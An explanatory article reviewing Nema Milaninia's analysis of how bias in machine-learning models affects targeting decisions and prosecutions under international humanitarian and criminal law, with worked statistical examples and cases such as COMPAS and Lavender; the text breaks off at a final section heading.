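# Nema Milaninia on machine-learning bias in international criminal and humanitarian law

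## What does the article argue, and what law does it rely on?

In *Biases in machine learning models and big data analytics* (2021), the US lawyer Nema Milaninia argues that ordinary human biases pass into machine-learning models, and that this has consequences under international humanitarian law and international criminal law. Machine-learning models are software that finds patterns in example data and applies them to new cases. In the 2010s, human rights groups began using them to search satellite images and video for traces of atrocities, and armed forces began building them into weapons and targeting. International humanitarian law governs how armies fight and whom they must spare. Under international criminal law, courts try individuals for war crimes, crimes against humanity, genocide and aggression.

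The article appeared in *Digital technologies and war*, issue 913 of the International Review of the Red Cross, a peer-reviewed journal. Cambridge University Press publishes the journal with the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the Geneva organisation that protects and assists victims of war. The issue is dated April 2020, but the article and the issue's *Cover and Front matter* (2021) went online on 18 March 2021, so citations may give either year. The issue's editorial, *The role of digital technologies in humanitarian law, policy and action* by Rejali and Heiniger, gave two reasons for the theme: digital tools were changing relief work, and they were becoming means and methods of warfare. Half of Milaninia's article fits the second reason. The other half, on criminal investigations, fits neither very well.

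According to the Guernica 37 Centre's profile *Nema Milaninia*, Milaninia was a trial lawyer in the Office of the Prosecutor, which investigates and prosecutes cases at the International Criminal Court, and worked on appeals for the prosecutor of the Yugoslavia tribunal. He then joined Alphabet, Google's parent company. A disclaimer in the article separates his views from those of the Office of the Prosecutor and Google, which suggests he wrote it around the time of that move. He adds that he had no first-hand knowledge of the investigations he describes, so the article is legal analysis rather than an insider's account of how the Court uses software.

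He has continued to work on related subjects since. Just Security's page *Nema Milaninia* lists him as a former senior adviser on international criminal law and technology policy at the US State Department, and Freshfields' profile *Nema Milaninia* dates the post between 2022 and 2024. He is now a partner at the law firm Freshfields, where his work has included defending a technology company in state inquiries into alleged bias in AI systems. In March 2026 he and five colleagues warned in a Freshfields client note, *White House Publishes AI Legislative Framework to Preempt State AI Regulation* (2026), that federal agencies and state laws may place conflicting demands on companies over bias mitigation. The note deals with domestic regulation and does not discuss war or the courts.

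### The thesis

Milaninia begins with the volume of evidence. In the case against Ratko Mladić, the wartime commander of the Bosnian Serb army, the parties called 377 witnesses and the judges admitted more than 10,000 exhibits. Smartphones and social media have since added user-generated content (the posts, photographs and videos that ordinary people put online), which people now produce faster than anyone can review it. Milaninia expects machine learning to make reviewing this material easier and to find things that human reviewers would miss.

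Several of his examples were already in use around 2020. In Mexico, statisticians and human rights groups built a model to predict which municipalities were likely to hold undiscovered mass graves. Other projects looked for burnt homes and schools in Darfur, identified cluster munitions in videos from Syria, or checked footage for signs of forgery. States were also building models into weapon systems to better distinguish between civilians, allied soldiers and enemy combatants when targeting. He sees a possible gain here too, and cites a 2019 chapter by the law professor Peter Margulies on using AI to improve compliance with humanitarian law.

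Military models come in two broad forms, and the difference matters legally. A decision support system informs or recommends a decision that a person then takes. Once someone switches it on, an autonomous weapon system selects and attacks targets without further human action. As Rejali and Heiniger put it, the user therefore does not know which specific target it will strike, or where or when.

Milaninia weighs the benefits against two kinds of harm. Models can reinforce and even accelerate existing racial, political and gender inequalities. They can also give a distorted picture of the facts on the ground. The second harm matters more legally, since a commander approving a strike and a prosecutor asking for a warrant both act on what they understand the facts to be. The article therefore first describes five kinds of bias, which Milaninia offers as a small selection from well over a hundred,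 and then discusses the legal consequences.

### How a model learns, and how it learns the wrong thing

The ICRC writes in *Artificial intelligence and machine learning in armed conflict*, a position paper reprinted in the same issue of the journal, that a machine-learning system's training data ultimately define the way it functions. This is close to literally true. In the most common method, developers collect examples and label each with the right answer, such as whether a satellite image shows a destroyed house. The model starts with arbitrary internal settings and produces a prediction for every example. A training program measures how far the predictions are from the right answers, adjusts the settings slightly to reduce the average error, and repeats this many thousands of times. The developers then test the model on examples they held back and, if it scores well enough, use it on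 new images.

The trouble lies in the word "average". Suppose that investigators have 1,000 images, 950 from towns and 50 from villages. The figure that training tries to reduce is then

average error = 0.95 × (error on towns) + 0.05 × (error on villages).

If 95 per cent of the training images show towns and the rest show villages, cutting the error on towns by one percentage point improves the overall score as much as cutting the error on villages by nineteen. A model that gets every town right and every village wrong scores 95 per cent. It scores the same in testing if the images that the developers kept back have the same mix, so nobody has reason to worry until the model is used in a region of villages. Collecting ten times as many images in the same proportions does not help. This is a problem for "big data", the usual name for data sets so large that only computers can search them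 for patterns, because their size makes them look trustworthy.

A model can also amplify an inequality in its training data as well as repeat it. Milaninia cites a 2017 report in *Wired* by Tom Simonite about researchers who tested image-labelling software. In their training photographs, cooking was about 33 per cent more likely to involve a woman than a man. In the labels that the trained model gave to new photographs, the gap was 68 per cent. When a picture is unclear, "woman" is the more likely label for a person at a stove, and a model that always chooses the more likely label will label cooks as women more often than the training photographs did.

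A good score also does not show that a model has learned what its makers intended. Masha Medvedeva, Michel Vols and Martijn Wieling, whose 2020 study Milaninia also cites, trained models to predict whether the European Court of Human Rights would find a violation. The models were right about 75 per cent of the time on average. Accuracy fell to between 58 and 68 per cent when they were trained on older cases and tested on later ones, which is how anyone would use them in practice. A model given only the judges' surnames still reached 65 per cent.

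Such bias can arise without a prejudiced programmer. A later ICRC post on relief work, *How AI learns and what it misses* (2025), attributes the danger more to poorly matched data and the assumptions in them than to ill intent. This is awkward for the law, particularly criminal law, where intent matters a great deal.

### The law of war

Humanitarian law applies only during armed conflict. Milaninia takes the usual test from the Yugoslavia tribunal's 1995 decision in the Duško Tadić case, under which an armed conflict exists when states use armed force against each other, or when there is protracted violence between a government and organised armed groups, or between such groups. The rules then bind all sides, whoever started the conflict. The main texts are the four Geneva Conventions of 1949 and Additional Protocol I of 1977. The United States has not ratified the protocol, but it accepts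 versions of the three rules that matter most here.

The first rule is distinction, which allows attackers to target only combatants and military objectives, never civilians or civilian objects. Civilians lose this protection only while they take a direct part in the fighting, and if there is doubt about a person's status, the attacker must treat them as a civilian. A model that classifies people in drone footage as fighters or others performs part of this task, and skewed training examples could change whom it classifies as a fighter without anyone having decided on that change.

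Even a lawful target may have civilians nearby. The rule of proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian deaths, injuries and damage would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. The test is what a reasonable commander would have expected from the information available at the time, not how many people actually died. An error in a model's estimate of how many people are in a building therefore directly affects the proportionality assessment.

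The duty of precautions governs how commanders get that information. They must take constant care to spare civilians, do everything feasible to verify that a target is military, choose weapons and tactics that keep civilian harm low, and call off an attack if it becomes clear that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive. The word "feasible" is open to interpretation, and the drafters of the 1977 protocol had no reason to consider whether checking a model for bias before relying on it is feasible and therefore obligatory. States party to the protocol must also carry out a weapons review, which checks whether any new weapon is lawful before they use it.

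### From a breach to a crime

A state can break these rules without anyone committing a crime. Under the Rome Statute, the 1998 treaty that created the International Criminal Court, a disproportionate attack in a war between states is a war crime only if the person who launched it did so intentionally, knowing that the civilian harm would be *clearly* excessive. For crimes against humanity, the acts must be part of a widespread or systematic attack on a civilian population. Proving such an attack takes evidence of a pattern, and machine-learning models produce patterns.

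The Court sits in The Hague and began work in 2002. It tries individuals, not states, and steps in only where national authorities are unwilling or unable to act genuinely. It can normally reach crimes on the territory of its member states or by their nationals, and other situations if the UN Security Council refers them. Its judges ask for more as a case advances:

| Decision | Standard | Rome Statute |
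|---|---|---|
| Let the prosecutor open an investigation on the office's own initiative | reasonable basis to proceed | Article 15 |
| Issue an arrest warrant | reasonable grounds to believe | Article 58(1) |
| Send the case to trial | substantial grounds to believe | Article 61(7) |
| Convict | beyond reasonable doubt | Article 66(3) |

The case of Omar al-Bashir, then president of Sudan, shows the difference between the second row and the last most clearly. In March 2009 the judges issued a warrant but left out genocide, because genocidal intent was not the only reasonable conclusion from the prosecution's material. The Appeals Chamber overturned that reasoning in February 2010. It held that making a prosecutor rule out every other reasonable reading amounts to demanding proof beyond reasonable doubt, which is not required at the warrant stage. Milaninia likewise says that, for a warrant,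 the prosecution's reading of the evidence need only be a reasonable one. He cites the 2009 decision for this, although the appeal ruling is the firmer authority.

Biased data could therefore do the most damage early in the process. A plausible but skewed analysis might be enough to open an investigation or support a warrant, though it would probably not survive a trial. The Court's 2017 warrant for the Libyan commander Mahmoud al-Werfalli already relied on videos from social media. It is harder to catch the error when a model misses crimes in one region or against one group. There may then be no case at all, so a strict standard of proof at trial would not help those victims.

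### How new was it?

Milaninia's claim that little had been written on the subject is too strong for weapons. The UN Institute for Disarmament Research had published *Algorithmic Bias and the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* in 2018, which he cites just before his list of biases. The statisticians Megan Price and Patrick Ball had written in 2014 about selection bias in counts of war deaths. Lawyers had also argued for years over "signature strikes", drone attacks on unidentified people whose behaviour fits a pattern. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), in *Bias in military AI* (2024), cites a 2013 article by Kevin Jon Heller on such strikes when it discusses the assumption that men of a certain age in a certain place are lawful targets.

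The claim holds up better for international criminal law. Yvonne McDermott, Alexa Koenig and Daragh Murray published a closely related article on investigations, also in 2021, and Milaninia thanks Koenig, among others, for comments. The new part of his article seems to be a single account of bias that covers both the decision to attack and the decision to prosecute.

Later writing has dealt mostly with the military half of Milaninia's subject. Three years after his article, the ICRC's blog still gave a post on bias in military AI the title *Falling under the radar* (2024). The post sorts bias by whether it enters through the data, the design and development, or the use. Much of Milaninia's evidence about biased models comes from civilian life, so his argument needs that evidence to apply to military AI too. The post gives two reasons to think it does: civilian companies increasingly work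 with armed forces, and the underlying techniques are the same. Another post, *Constant care must be taken to address bias in military AI* (2025), whose title echoes the duty of precautions, extends the list of biases beyond race and gender to disability, age, class, language and culture, and warns that they may undermine compliance with humanitarian law. Both posts share Milaninia's concern, but that alone doesn't show that they took it from him.

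## How does human bias get into a model, and how good is the evidence?

Milaninia's five biases overlap, but they act at different points between an event in a war and a decision about it. All five appear in the fairness lessons of Google's introductory course on machine learning, so they are closer to an engineer's checklist than to a theory of how models go wrong.

| Bias | What it is | Where it mostly acts |
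|---|---|---|
| Implicit bias | Assumptions that people make from their own experience without noticing | Building the model, especially when people choose categories and label examples |
| Selection bias | Distortion that arises because the data come from an unrepresentative part of what happened | Gathering data |
| Reporting bias | Distortion that arises because people talk about or record some events more than others | Gathering data, often before any developer is involved |
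| Group attribution bias | Treating what is true of some individuals as true of their whole group | Building the model |
| Automation bias | The tendency to trust a computer's answer over other evidence, whatever its error rate | Using the output |

Ingvild Bode's 2024 ICRC post, which sorts bias into data, design and use, also places automation bias under use. Bode's three headings match the right-hand column fairly well, but they include problems that none of the five names covers. One is feedback, in which people act on a model's output and their actions produce the data for the next model. If a model directs patrols to one valley, the patrols will probably find fighters there, and next year's training data will contain more records of fighters from that valley. Another is amplification during training, as with the cooking photographs. Armed forces may also have a narrower range of training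 data than civilian developers, perhaps from a single conflict and one type of operation.

In *Does Military AI Have Gender?*, a report for the UN Institute for Disarmament Research, Chandler (2021) points out that statisticians use "bias" to mean a systematic difference between a sample and the population, while lawyers use it to mean a judgment based on prejudice instead of fact. A sample can match the population perfectly and still carry that population's inequalities into a model. Milaninia's list mixes these meanings. Selection and reporting bias are statistical problems, and the evidence for them is much better than the evidence he gives for implicit and group attribution bias.

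### Which killings get recorded

Suppose that armed groups kill 100 people in a city and 100 in the countryside around it. Journalists and activists record 90 per cent of the urban killings and 20 per cent of the rural ones. An investigator then has 90 urban records and 20 rural records, so the urban share is

90 / (90 + 20) = 82 per cent,

although the true share is 50 per cent. A model that learns from these records where killings happen will expect about four and a half in the city for every one in the countryside.

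As with the village images, more records from the same sources do not help. If the war continues until 1,000 people have died in each place, the investigator will have 900 urban records and 200 rural ones, so 82 per cent will still be urban. An investigator who knew the reporting rates could correct the counts, since 90 / 0.9 and 20 / 0.2 both come to 100, but could not work out those rates from the 110 records. An investigator who guessed that the rural rate was 40 per cent would estimate 50 rural killings and still believe that two thirds of the violence was urban.

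Milaninia classifies this urban-rural gap as reporting bias. Price and Ball (2014), in *Big Data, Selection Bias, and the Statistical Patterns of Mortality in Conflict*, use nearly the same example but call it selection bias. They use "reporting bias" for what witnesses and interviewees reveal or hide. The label matters less than the remedy, which depends on why the information is missing. A documentation group with no staff in the countryside can send some, but if a family is too frightened to talk about a killing, choosing better among the existing sources won't uncover the killing.

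Price and Ball, of the Human Rights Data Analysis Group (HRDAG), concentrate on what they call event size bias. A market bombing that kills many people in public attracts reporters, while the killing of one person at night may leave no record if the gunman hides the body. Their clearest case is the Syrian governorate of Tartus, where they compared four lists of the dead. All four show a peak in May 2013, when a massacre allegedly took place in Banias. Three show very little violence before or after it. The fourth, from the Violations Documentation Centre, shows killings rising month after month for a year beforehand, and even this list may have missed a great deal. An analyst without it would have taken the massacre for an isolated event, and might have advised aid groups that Tartus was otherwise fairly safe.

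For Iraq, Price and Ball used the Iraq Body Count, a database built largely from media reports. Nearly a third of the incidents with a single victim had only one source and almost none had three or more, while few of the largest incidents rested on one source. They make the reasonable but indirect inference that many small incidents had no source and so never entered the database. Carpenter and colleagues, whom they cite, had earlier compared the database with the US military's own log. About 94 per cent of incidents with at least 20 deaths probably appeared in both, against 17 per cent of single killings. Price and Ball later corrected their Iraq analysis and published the new version in a statistics journal (HRDAG, *Update of Iraq and Syria Data in New Paper*, 2015), so the exact proportions in the 2014 article should not carry much weight.

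Reporting rates also change over time, for example when journalists tire of a war. Suppose there are 100 killings in March, of which the press records 60 per cent, and 150 in April, of which it records 30 per cent. The number of records falls from 60 to 45, although killings have risen by half. A model trained on these records to give early warning of atrocities would rate April as calmer than March. Price and Ball are particularly wary of technical fixes for this problem. They write that some of the most severely biased datasets they have studied came from automated or partly automated collection.

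### The evidence from Afghanistan

War reporting can rarely be checked against a nearly complete record. Weidmann (2016), in *A Closer Look at Reporting Bias in Conflict Event Data*, did this for Afghanistan by comparing international news reports with a military dataset that contains almost all insurgent attacks. Milaninia quotes his finding that fewer than 30 per cent of the attacks that caused casualties in 2008 appeared in the international news. Öberg (2025), in *Measurement Sophistry*, a paper on how researchers compare conflict datasets, considers comparisons with near-complete records especially useful because they allow researchers to assess whether a dataset is valid.

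Attacks in areas with mobile phone coverage were more likely to make the news, presumably because witnesses there could call someone. Milaninia says phone coverage largely determined what was reported. This is a stronger claim than Weidmann's own summary, which describes phone coverage as a "robust predictor", because a factor can predict reporting reliably and still leave most of the variation unexplained.

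The gap is large enough to produce a false finding. In news reports, phone coverage goes with more insurgent violence, but in the military records the effect disappears. Weidmann also proposed a test for places without such records. News organisations will report an attack that kills twenty people whether or not there is a phone signal, so an effect that comes from reporting should shrink as attacks become deadlier. He found that pattern when he applied the test to a 2013 study of phones and violence in Africa by Hollenbach and Pierskalla. They disagreed and ran the test again. In a version that ranked events by the best estimate of deaths and broke ties with the highest estimate, the results did not suggest reporting bias.

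The Afghan comparison is a direct check rather than an inference from a pattern, so it does not depend on how that argument is resolved. But its records come from one side of the war and cover attacks by the other, so they cannot show how well the press covered killings by government or foreign forces.

The evidence above concerns records, while Milaninia's claim is about models. How far the problem carries over depends on what the model does. A model that predicts where mass graves or attacks are likely learns from how often they appear in its training data, so a skew in reporting passes directly into its predictions. A model that recognises cluster munitions in video is less affected. Even if rural videos are underrepresented, it can cope as long as it has enough of them to learn what a munition looks like in a field. Haas's 2025 ICRC post on relief work describes a case of the first kind.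 If satellite images and phone data cluster where the media and donors have been active, a model may treat past visibility as a sign of present need. Haas doesn't measure this effect, but the argument follows closely from the arithmetic above.

### Correcting the record

Milaninia cites a US Army study as an example of how to deal with missing reports. The researchers wanted to predict which female soldiers faced a high risk of sexual assault, so that the army could direct prevention to them. Because they knew the army's administrative records were incomplete, they trained one set of models on the recorded cases and another on assaults that women had disclosed in a representative survey, and combined the two with a method called capture-recapture.

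The method came from counting animals. Suppose that one list of victims has 60 names, another has 50, and 30 names are on both. Half of the first list also appears on the second, which suggests that the second list caught half of all victims. The estimated total is

(60 × 50) / 30 = 100.

Together the lists contain 80 different names, so about 20 victims are on neither list. Price and Ball favour a version of this method that uses several lists.

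Estimating a total from the overlap between two lists assumes that being on one list does not make a person more likely to be on the other. That assumption often fails in war. The victims of a public massacre, for example, tend to be on every list, which makes the overlap too large and the estimated total too small. Milaninia reports the army researchers' estimate that at most 46.5 per cent of assaults had come to light, either through the authorities or in the survey. The "at most" probably reflects the same problem, since a woman who reports an assault to the authorities may also be more willing to mention it in a survey.

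It is a good example of looking for a second source before trusting the first. The setting is unusually easy, though, because an army knows who all its soldiers are and can survey a representative sample of them, which nobody can do for the population of a war zone.

### From cadets to models

Milaninia draws on psychology for evidence of implicit and group attribution bias. In a 2009 experiment at Norwich University, a military college in Vermont, cadets saw a picture of a man and then, very briefly, an object. They had to decide quickly whether to shoot, and were supposed to do so only if the object was a gun rather than a tool. The cadets recognised guns faster after seeing men in traditional Middle Eastern dress, but they also mistook tools for guns more often.

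In a later study, *Police officers' prejudice and distrust towards racialized groups*, police officers and civilians responded faster to armed Arab targets than to armed White ones and made fewer mistakes about them. The differences were fairly small, about 0.34 and 0.23 standard deviations. These targets really were armed, so the results do not replicate the cadets' mistakes with tools, but in both experiments the group a person appeared to belong to affected a decision about a weapon.

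Milaninia then writes that machine-learning models respond the same way. The experiment cannot show this, because it tested people. The cadets had a fraction of a second to respond and may have felt threatened, whereas a model can only acquire the association from its data. It could plausibly do so through labelling errors. If analysts labelling drone footage wrongly marked 8 per cent of unarmed men in traditional dress as armed, but only 4 per cent of other unarmed men, a model trained on those labels would tend to reproduce the difference. Analysts usually have longer than the cadets did, though, and can replay the footage, so the difference may be much smaller or absent. A better test of Milaninia's claim than more experiments on cadets would be to have a second team label the same footage carefully, train a model on each set of labels and compare the errors.

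A model could also make the same mistake even with correct labels. If nearly every man in traditional dress in the training data is carrying a rifle, because the footage comes from raids, the model may learn to treat the clothes as evidence of a rifle. This is selection bias, and training the analysts to notice their prejudices would not fix it.

Most direct tests of models have been on civilian software. Bode cites the Gender Shades project by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, which tested three commercial face-analysis programs. All three did far better on men than on women and generally better on lighter skin, and the worst failed on about a third of dark-skinned women. Programs later found to have such problems had often seemed to work during testing. This makes it plausible that a military model could fail for some groups without anyone noticing, but classifying a portrait is a very different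 task from telling a rifle from a shovel in aerial video.

It is also hard to predict from results with civilian software which group a military model would fail. Chandler notes that voice and image recognition software works better for men. In war, however, the common assumption that men are fighters could make a model worse at recognising male civilians as civilians. Chandler found little research on military models in 2021.

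Some later evidence exists, but it deals with different questions. In 2025 Benjamin Jensen and colleagues gave seven language models 400 invented foreign policy scenarios, including military crises. All seven showed some bias between countries, often recommending less escalation for China and Russia than for the United States and Britain. So models can treat groups differently in a military setting, at least when the groups are states and the output is advice. The models tested are now old, and the result is little help in judging whether an image model would mistake a farmer for a fighter.

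### Trusting the output

Automation bias comes in at the last step, and it matters because human review is the usual safeguard against the other four. If a model is wrong in 10 of every 100 cases, a reviewer who looks at the evidence afresh might catch seven of the errors. If seeing the model's answer first reduces that to two, eight errors get through, and the organisation can still say that a person checked every case.

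Bode describes the evidence for automation bias as considerable but drawn from outside the military. An experiment by Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, published in 2024, is somewhat closer to a military setting. They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft, with advice from either a person or an AI system. People who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge were the most likely to trust it too much, and this tendency levelled off among people who knew more.

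This complicates Milaninia's account, in which the danger is mainly too much trust. Some users will ignore a model that is right, which can also lead to deaths if the model is warning that a building is full of civilians. The participants were members of the public and no lives were at stake, so the experiment does not establish how trained officers behave. It does suggest that familiarity with AI affects the size of the problem, and armed forces can change that familiarity through training.

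### COMPAS and the Loomis case

Milaninia's main legal example is COMPAS, a commercial risk score used in US criminal justice to estimate how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica compared the scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, with what happened to them over the next two years. Among people who did not reoffend, 45 per cent of Black defendants had received a medium or high score, against 23 per cent of white defendants. Among those who did reoffend, 48 per cent of white defendants had received a low score, against 28 per cent of Black defendants.

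Northpointe, the company that made COMPAS, replied that ProPublica was using the wrong test. It argued that a given score should indicate the same likelihood of reoffending whatever the defendant's race. COMPAS did reasonably well by that standard. Among defendants with medium or high scores, about 63 per cent of Black defendants and 59 per cent of white defendants went on to reoffend.

Both sets of figures are right. The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova showed in 2017 how they fit together. For any group,

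false alarm rate = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − v) / v] × d,

where p is the share of the group that reoffends, v is the share of those flagged who reoffend, and d is the share of reoffenders whom the score flags. In the Broward data p was about 51 per cent for Black defendants and 39 per cent for white defendants. Putting in the other figures gives false alarm rates of about 44 and 23 per cent, which is ProPublica's gap apart from rounding. When p differs between groups, an imperfect score cannot have the same v and the same error rates for both. Its makers have to choose, and no amount of extra data will make the choice for them.

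The formula doesn't correct for errors in p, however. In these data, "reoffending" means being charged again, which depends partly on where the police patrol and whom they stop. If they watch Black neighbourhoods more closely, some of the difference in p comes from the same kind of reporting bias that affects counts of war deaths, though the Broward figures can't show how much.

In *State v. Loomis*, also in 2016, the Wisconsin Supreme Court considered whether a judge could use the score at all. Eric Loomis had pleaded guilty to fleeing a police officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The trial judge mentioned his high COMPAS scores when sentencing him to six years in prison. Loomis argued that he could not challenge a score whose formula the company kept secret.

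The court allowed judges to consider the score, but not to use it to decide whether someone goes to prison or for how long. Judges must give independent reasons for the sentence. Any report containing the score must warn them that the formula is secret, that nobody had validated the tool on Wisconsin's population, and that some studies suggest it disproportionately rates minority defendants as higher risk.

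Milaninia thinks this gave defendants no real protection. That overstates the law, because a judge who openly based a prison term on the score would now be making an appealable error, but in practice he is mostly right. The court did not make Northpointe disclose how it weighs its factors, so a defendant still cannot show that a particular score is wrong. The warnings also do not tell judges how much to discount the score, and a judge swayed by it may honestly believe that the other reasons were enough. The trial judge had said that the sentence would have been the same without COMPAS, and the Supreme Court let the sentence stand.

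## What would biased models mean for targeting and for blame when civilians die?

Milaninia uses two American attacks to show how a wrong belief about a target gets civilians killed. On 3 October 2015, the crew of a US gunship fired on a hospital run by Médecins Sans Frontières in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and killed 42 people. They were looking for a nearby building that the Taliban had seized. The aircraft had moved off its planned course, so its targeting system pointed at an empty field, and the crew instead chose the hospital, a large building close to the field that seemed to fit the description they had heard. When they flew back, the system pointed to the right building, but they kept the hospital as their target.

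On 3 July 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The crew were fighting Iranian gunboats at the time and mistook the airliner for an attacking jet. Some of them reported that it was descending towards the ship, although the combat system recorded it climbing.

Neither case involved machine learning. They are also poor examples of automation bias, since both crews disregarded a computer that was right, at least by the end. A supporter of autonomous weapon systems (AWS) could also cite them. Kevin Jon Heller argued in 2023 that AWS would be free of the negative emotions and mental shortcuts that distort soldiers' judgment. In *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (2025), Marta Bo replied that people still label the data and decide what a target looks like, so their biases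 are in the machine before anyone switches it on.

### What a score of 98 per cent can hide

Suppose that 10,000 civilians and 100 fighters live in a district, and that the civilians belong in equal numbers to two communities. A model searches phone records and drone footage for fighters, with these results:

| | People | Flagged as fighters |
|---|---|---|
| Civilians, first community | 5,000 | 50 (1%) |
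| Civilians, second community | 5,000 | 150 (3%) |
| Fighters | 100 | 90 (90%) |

The model classifies 9,890 of the 10,100 people correctly, or 98 per cent. Yet 200 of the 290 people it flags are civilians, and three quarters of those civilians come from the second community. Only 31 in every 100 people flagged are fighters, but a commander might take "98 per cent accurate" to mean that 98 are.

Removing the bias would halve the number of civilians in danger, but it would not make the list safe to act on. If the developers brought the second community's error rate down to 1 per cent as well, the model would flag 90 fighters and 100 civilians, so more than half the list would still be wrong. Fighters are so rare in the district that even a small error rate among civilians puts more civilians than fighters on the list.

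A model can also fail to detect people at all. Laura Bruun and Marta Bo distinguish this failure from misidentification in SIPRI's August 2025 report, *Bias in Military Artificial Intelligence and Compliance with International Humanitarian Law*. A system trained on data that includes no people in wheelchairs may not detect them in a target area. Software that estimates the number of civilians present by counting phones will miss those who don't have one.

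Milaninia fears that bias could skew the proportionality assessment. Suppose that software detects 40 phones in a block of flats and estimates the number of residents using data from a richer part of town, where there are three residents for every two phones. It reports 60 people. If the block actually has one phone for every five residents, 200 people live there. The commander then weighs the military advantage against fewer than a third of the people at risk, and may do so in good faith.

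Better estimates alone would not settle the legal question. *The erosion of human(e) judgement in targeting*, a study of proportionality and decision support systems, traces the habit of quantifying targeting to the Vietnam War. On its account, commanders must exhaust precautions before and while they weigh harm, so an officer with a figure of 60 would still have to ask how the software arrived at it.

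### Reviewing a model before anyone uses it

A weapons review under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I is supposed to catch such problems by determining whether a new weapon, means or method of warfare would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. The requirement clearly covers a drone that picks its own targets but not software for ordering spare parts. Software that recommends targets is harder to classify because it never harms anyone directly. There is a good case for reviewing it, however. If the 290 names determine whom the aircraft bomb, the software is part of how the state fights, regardless of how the procurement office classifies it.

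Milaninia argues that the review of such a system has to cover bias. Reviewers can hardly judge whether a model will tell civilians from fighters without knowing which civilians it gets wrong. He also doubts that testing could ever be enough, and statistics partly support him. Suppose the model's true error rate for civilians from the second community is 3 per cent, and testers have 100 pictures of them. The test has about a one in five chance of showing no more than one error, in which case the reviewers will think the model treats both communities alike.

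More pictures would solve that problem, but some situations are too rare to provide enough of them. SIPRI gives the example of surrender, which looks different from one culture to another and seldom appears in datasets in sufficient numbers. A weapon whose model has learned to recognise surrender by raised arms may fire on someone who surrenders in another way.

The United States is not bound by Article 36, but Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 sets fairly demanding testing rules for autonomous weapons. The 2012 version applied when Milaninia wrote, and the department replaced it in January 2023. The new version still requires that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. It calls for realistic testing, and for new testing if machine learning changes how a system operates. It also requires AI systems to be consistent with the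 department's ethical principles, one of which is to take deliberate steps to minimise unintended bias. But it sets no maximum error rate for any group, and because it covers weapon systems, software that only draws up a list of names could well fall outside it.

Milaninia's argument leads to one main piece of advice for states, which is to look for bias before they deploy a model and not to treat a good test result as final. SIPRI goes into more detail:

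- Reviewers should compare a system's results across demographic groups.
- Operators should know what the training data contained, how people labelled them and how the system did in testing.
- States should say publicly what they think the law requires of them on bias.

Most of the experts whom Bruun and Bo consulted would also keep autonomous weapons out of populated areas and limit them to objects that are military by nature, such as weapons depots. This seems the most useful suggestion, because it does not depend on finding every bias first. Collecting better data may mean more surveillance of the people a model is meant to protect, because the model needs data about a region's minorities, dialects and family structures. Some governments have more work to do than others. Sari and Evans (2026) write in *The military use of AI and the law of armed conflict* that Britain's Ministry of Defence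 has published detailed guidance on the ethics of military AI but remarkably little on the law.

### Can bias make a weapon unlawful in itself?

Milaninia goes further and suggests that bias could make a weapon indiscriminate by nature, and therefore unlawful wherever it is used. Under Additional Protocol I, an attack is indiscriminate if, among other things, it uses a weapon that cannot be directed at a specific military objective or whose effects cannot be limited as the law requires. The usual examples involve a weapon's physical limitations. In 2007, the Yugoslavia tribunal convicted the Croatian Serb leader Milan Martić over rocket attacks on Zagreb, finding that the unguided rockets, fired from close to their maximum range, could not hit specific targets.

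There is no agreed error rate at which a biased model becomes indiscriminate by nature. Bo asks whether 50 or 70 per cent would be enough and finds wide disagreement. The larger difficulty for Milaninia is that the proportion of wrong targets depends on where an army uses the model. If an army used the model from the example on a front line with 5,000 fighters and only 100 civilians, again from both communities equally, the same error rates would lead it to flag 4,500 fighters and two civilians. Calling the model indiscriminate by nature would be strange there, even though acting on its list in the district would be indefensible.

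His claim could hold for a weapon whose errors no operator can predict or confine in any setting. The ICRC argues more cautiously that autonomous weapons raise the risk of indiscriminate attacks because users have difficulty predicting and controlling them. For most biased models, though, the better conclusion is that particular uses are unlawful. An Article 36 review covers whether a weapon's use would be prohibited in some circumstances as well as in all of them, so it can end in a ban on using the model in towns.

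Some recent weapons raise a simpler problem than bias. Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, describes a swarm of ten drones that killed at least two soldiers near Bakhmut, in eastern Ukraine, about two years earlier. The Ukrainian drone maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy said that AI had identified the targets, and said of the chosen area, "we know everything will be dead". If everyone in an area is a target, whether any civilians are there matters much more than whether the model confuses one group with another. Castellanos-Jankiewicz adds that autonomous weapons killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026.

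### What is known about Lavender

Since Milaninia's article, the best-documented use of AI to nominate targets has been the Israeli military's use of Lavender in Gaza. In April 2024, the journalist Yuval Abraham reported on the software in *+972 Magazine*, drawing on interviews with six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. They said it had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants early in the war. One described spending about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, mainly to make sure the target was male.

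The sources said officers had also checked several hundred names by hand and found about 90 per cent correct. If both figures are right, the software marked some 3,700 people by mistake. Sources said it sometimes marked police officers, rescue workers, relatives of militants, or people who shared a militant's name. Checking that the target is male would catch these mistakes only if the person was a woman.

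Some of the errors may have come from assumptions about behaviour. Bo mentions that regularly changing phone numbers could count, along with other signs, towards classifying someone as a combatant. People who have fled their homes may also change phones often, so a sign that worked in peacetime could become misleading as the war went on.

The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants and said its systems were tools for analysts, who had to make their own checks. It has not published an error rate, so the 10 per cent figure rests on the officers' account. Outsiders do not know exactly what the officers counted as correct, which matters because a link to Hamas does not always make someone a lawful target. There is also no public breakdown of the errors by age, district or occupation. Lavender is good evidence that armies may act quickly on a model's output, as Milaninia feared,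 but it does not establish how much of the error was due to bias.

By October 2026, AI use had been reported in attacks in Iran, Ukraine and Venezuela as well as Gaza, according to SIPRI's *The military AI industry’s involvement in armed conflict* (2026), which describes the number of publicly reported cases as still small.

### Whom can a court blame?

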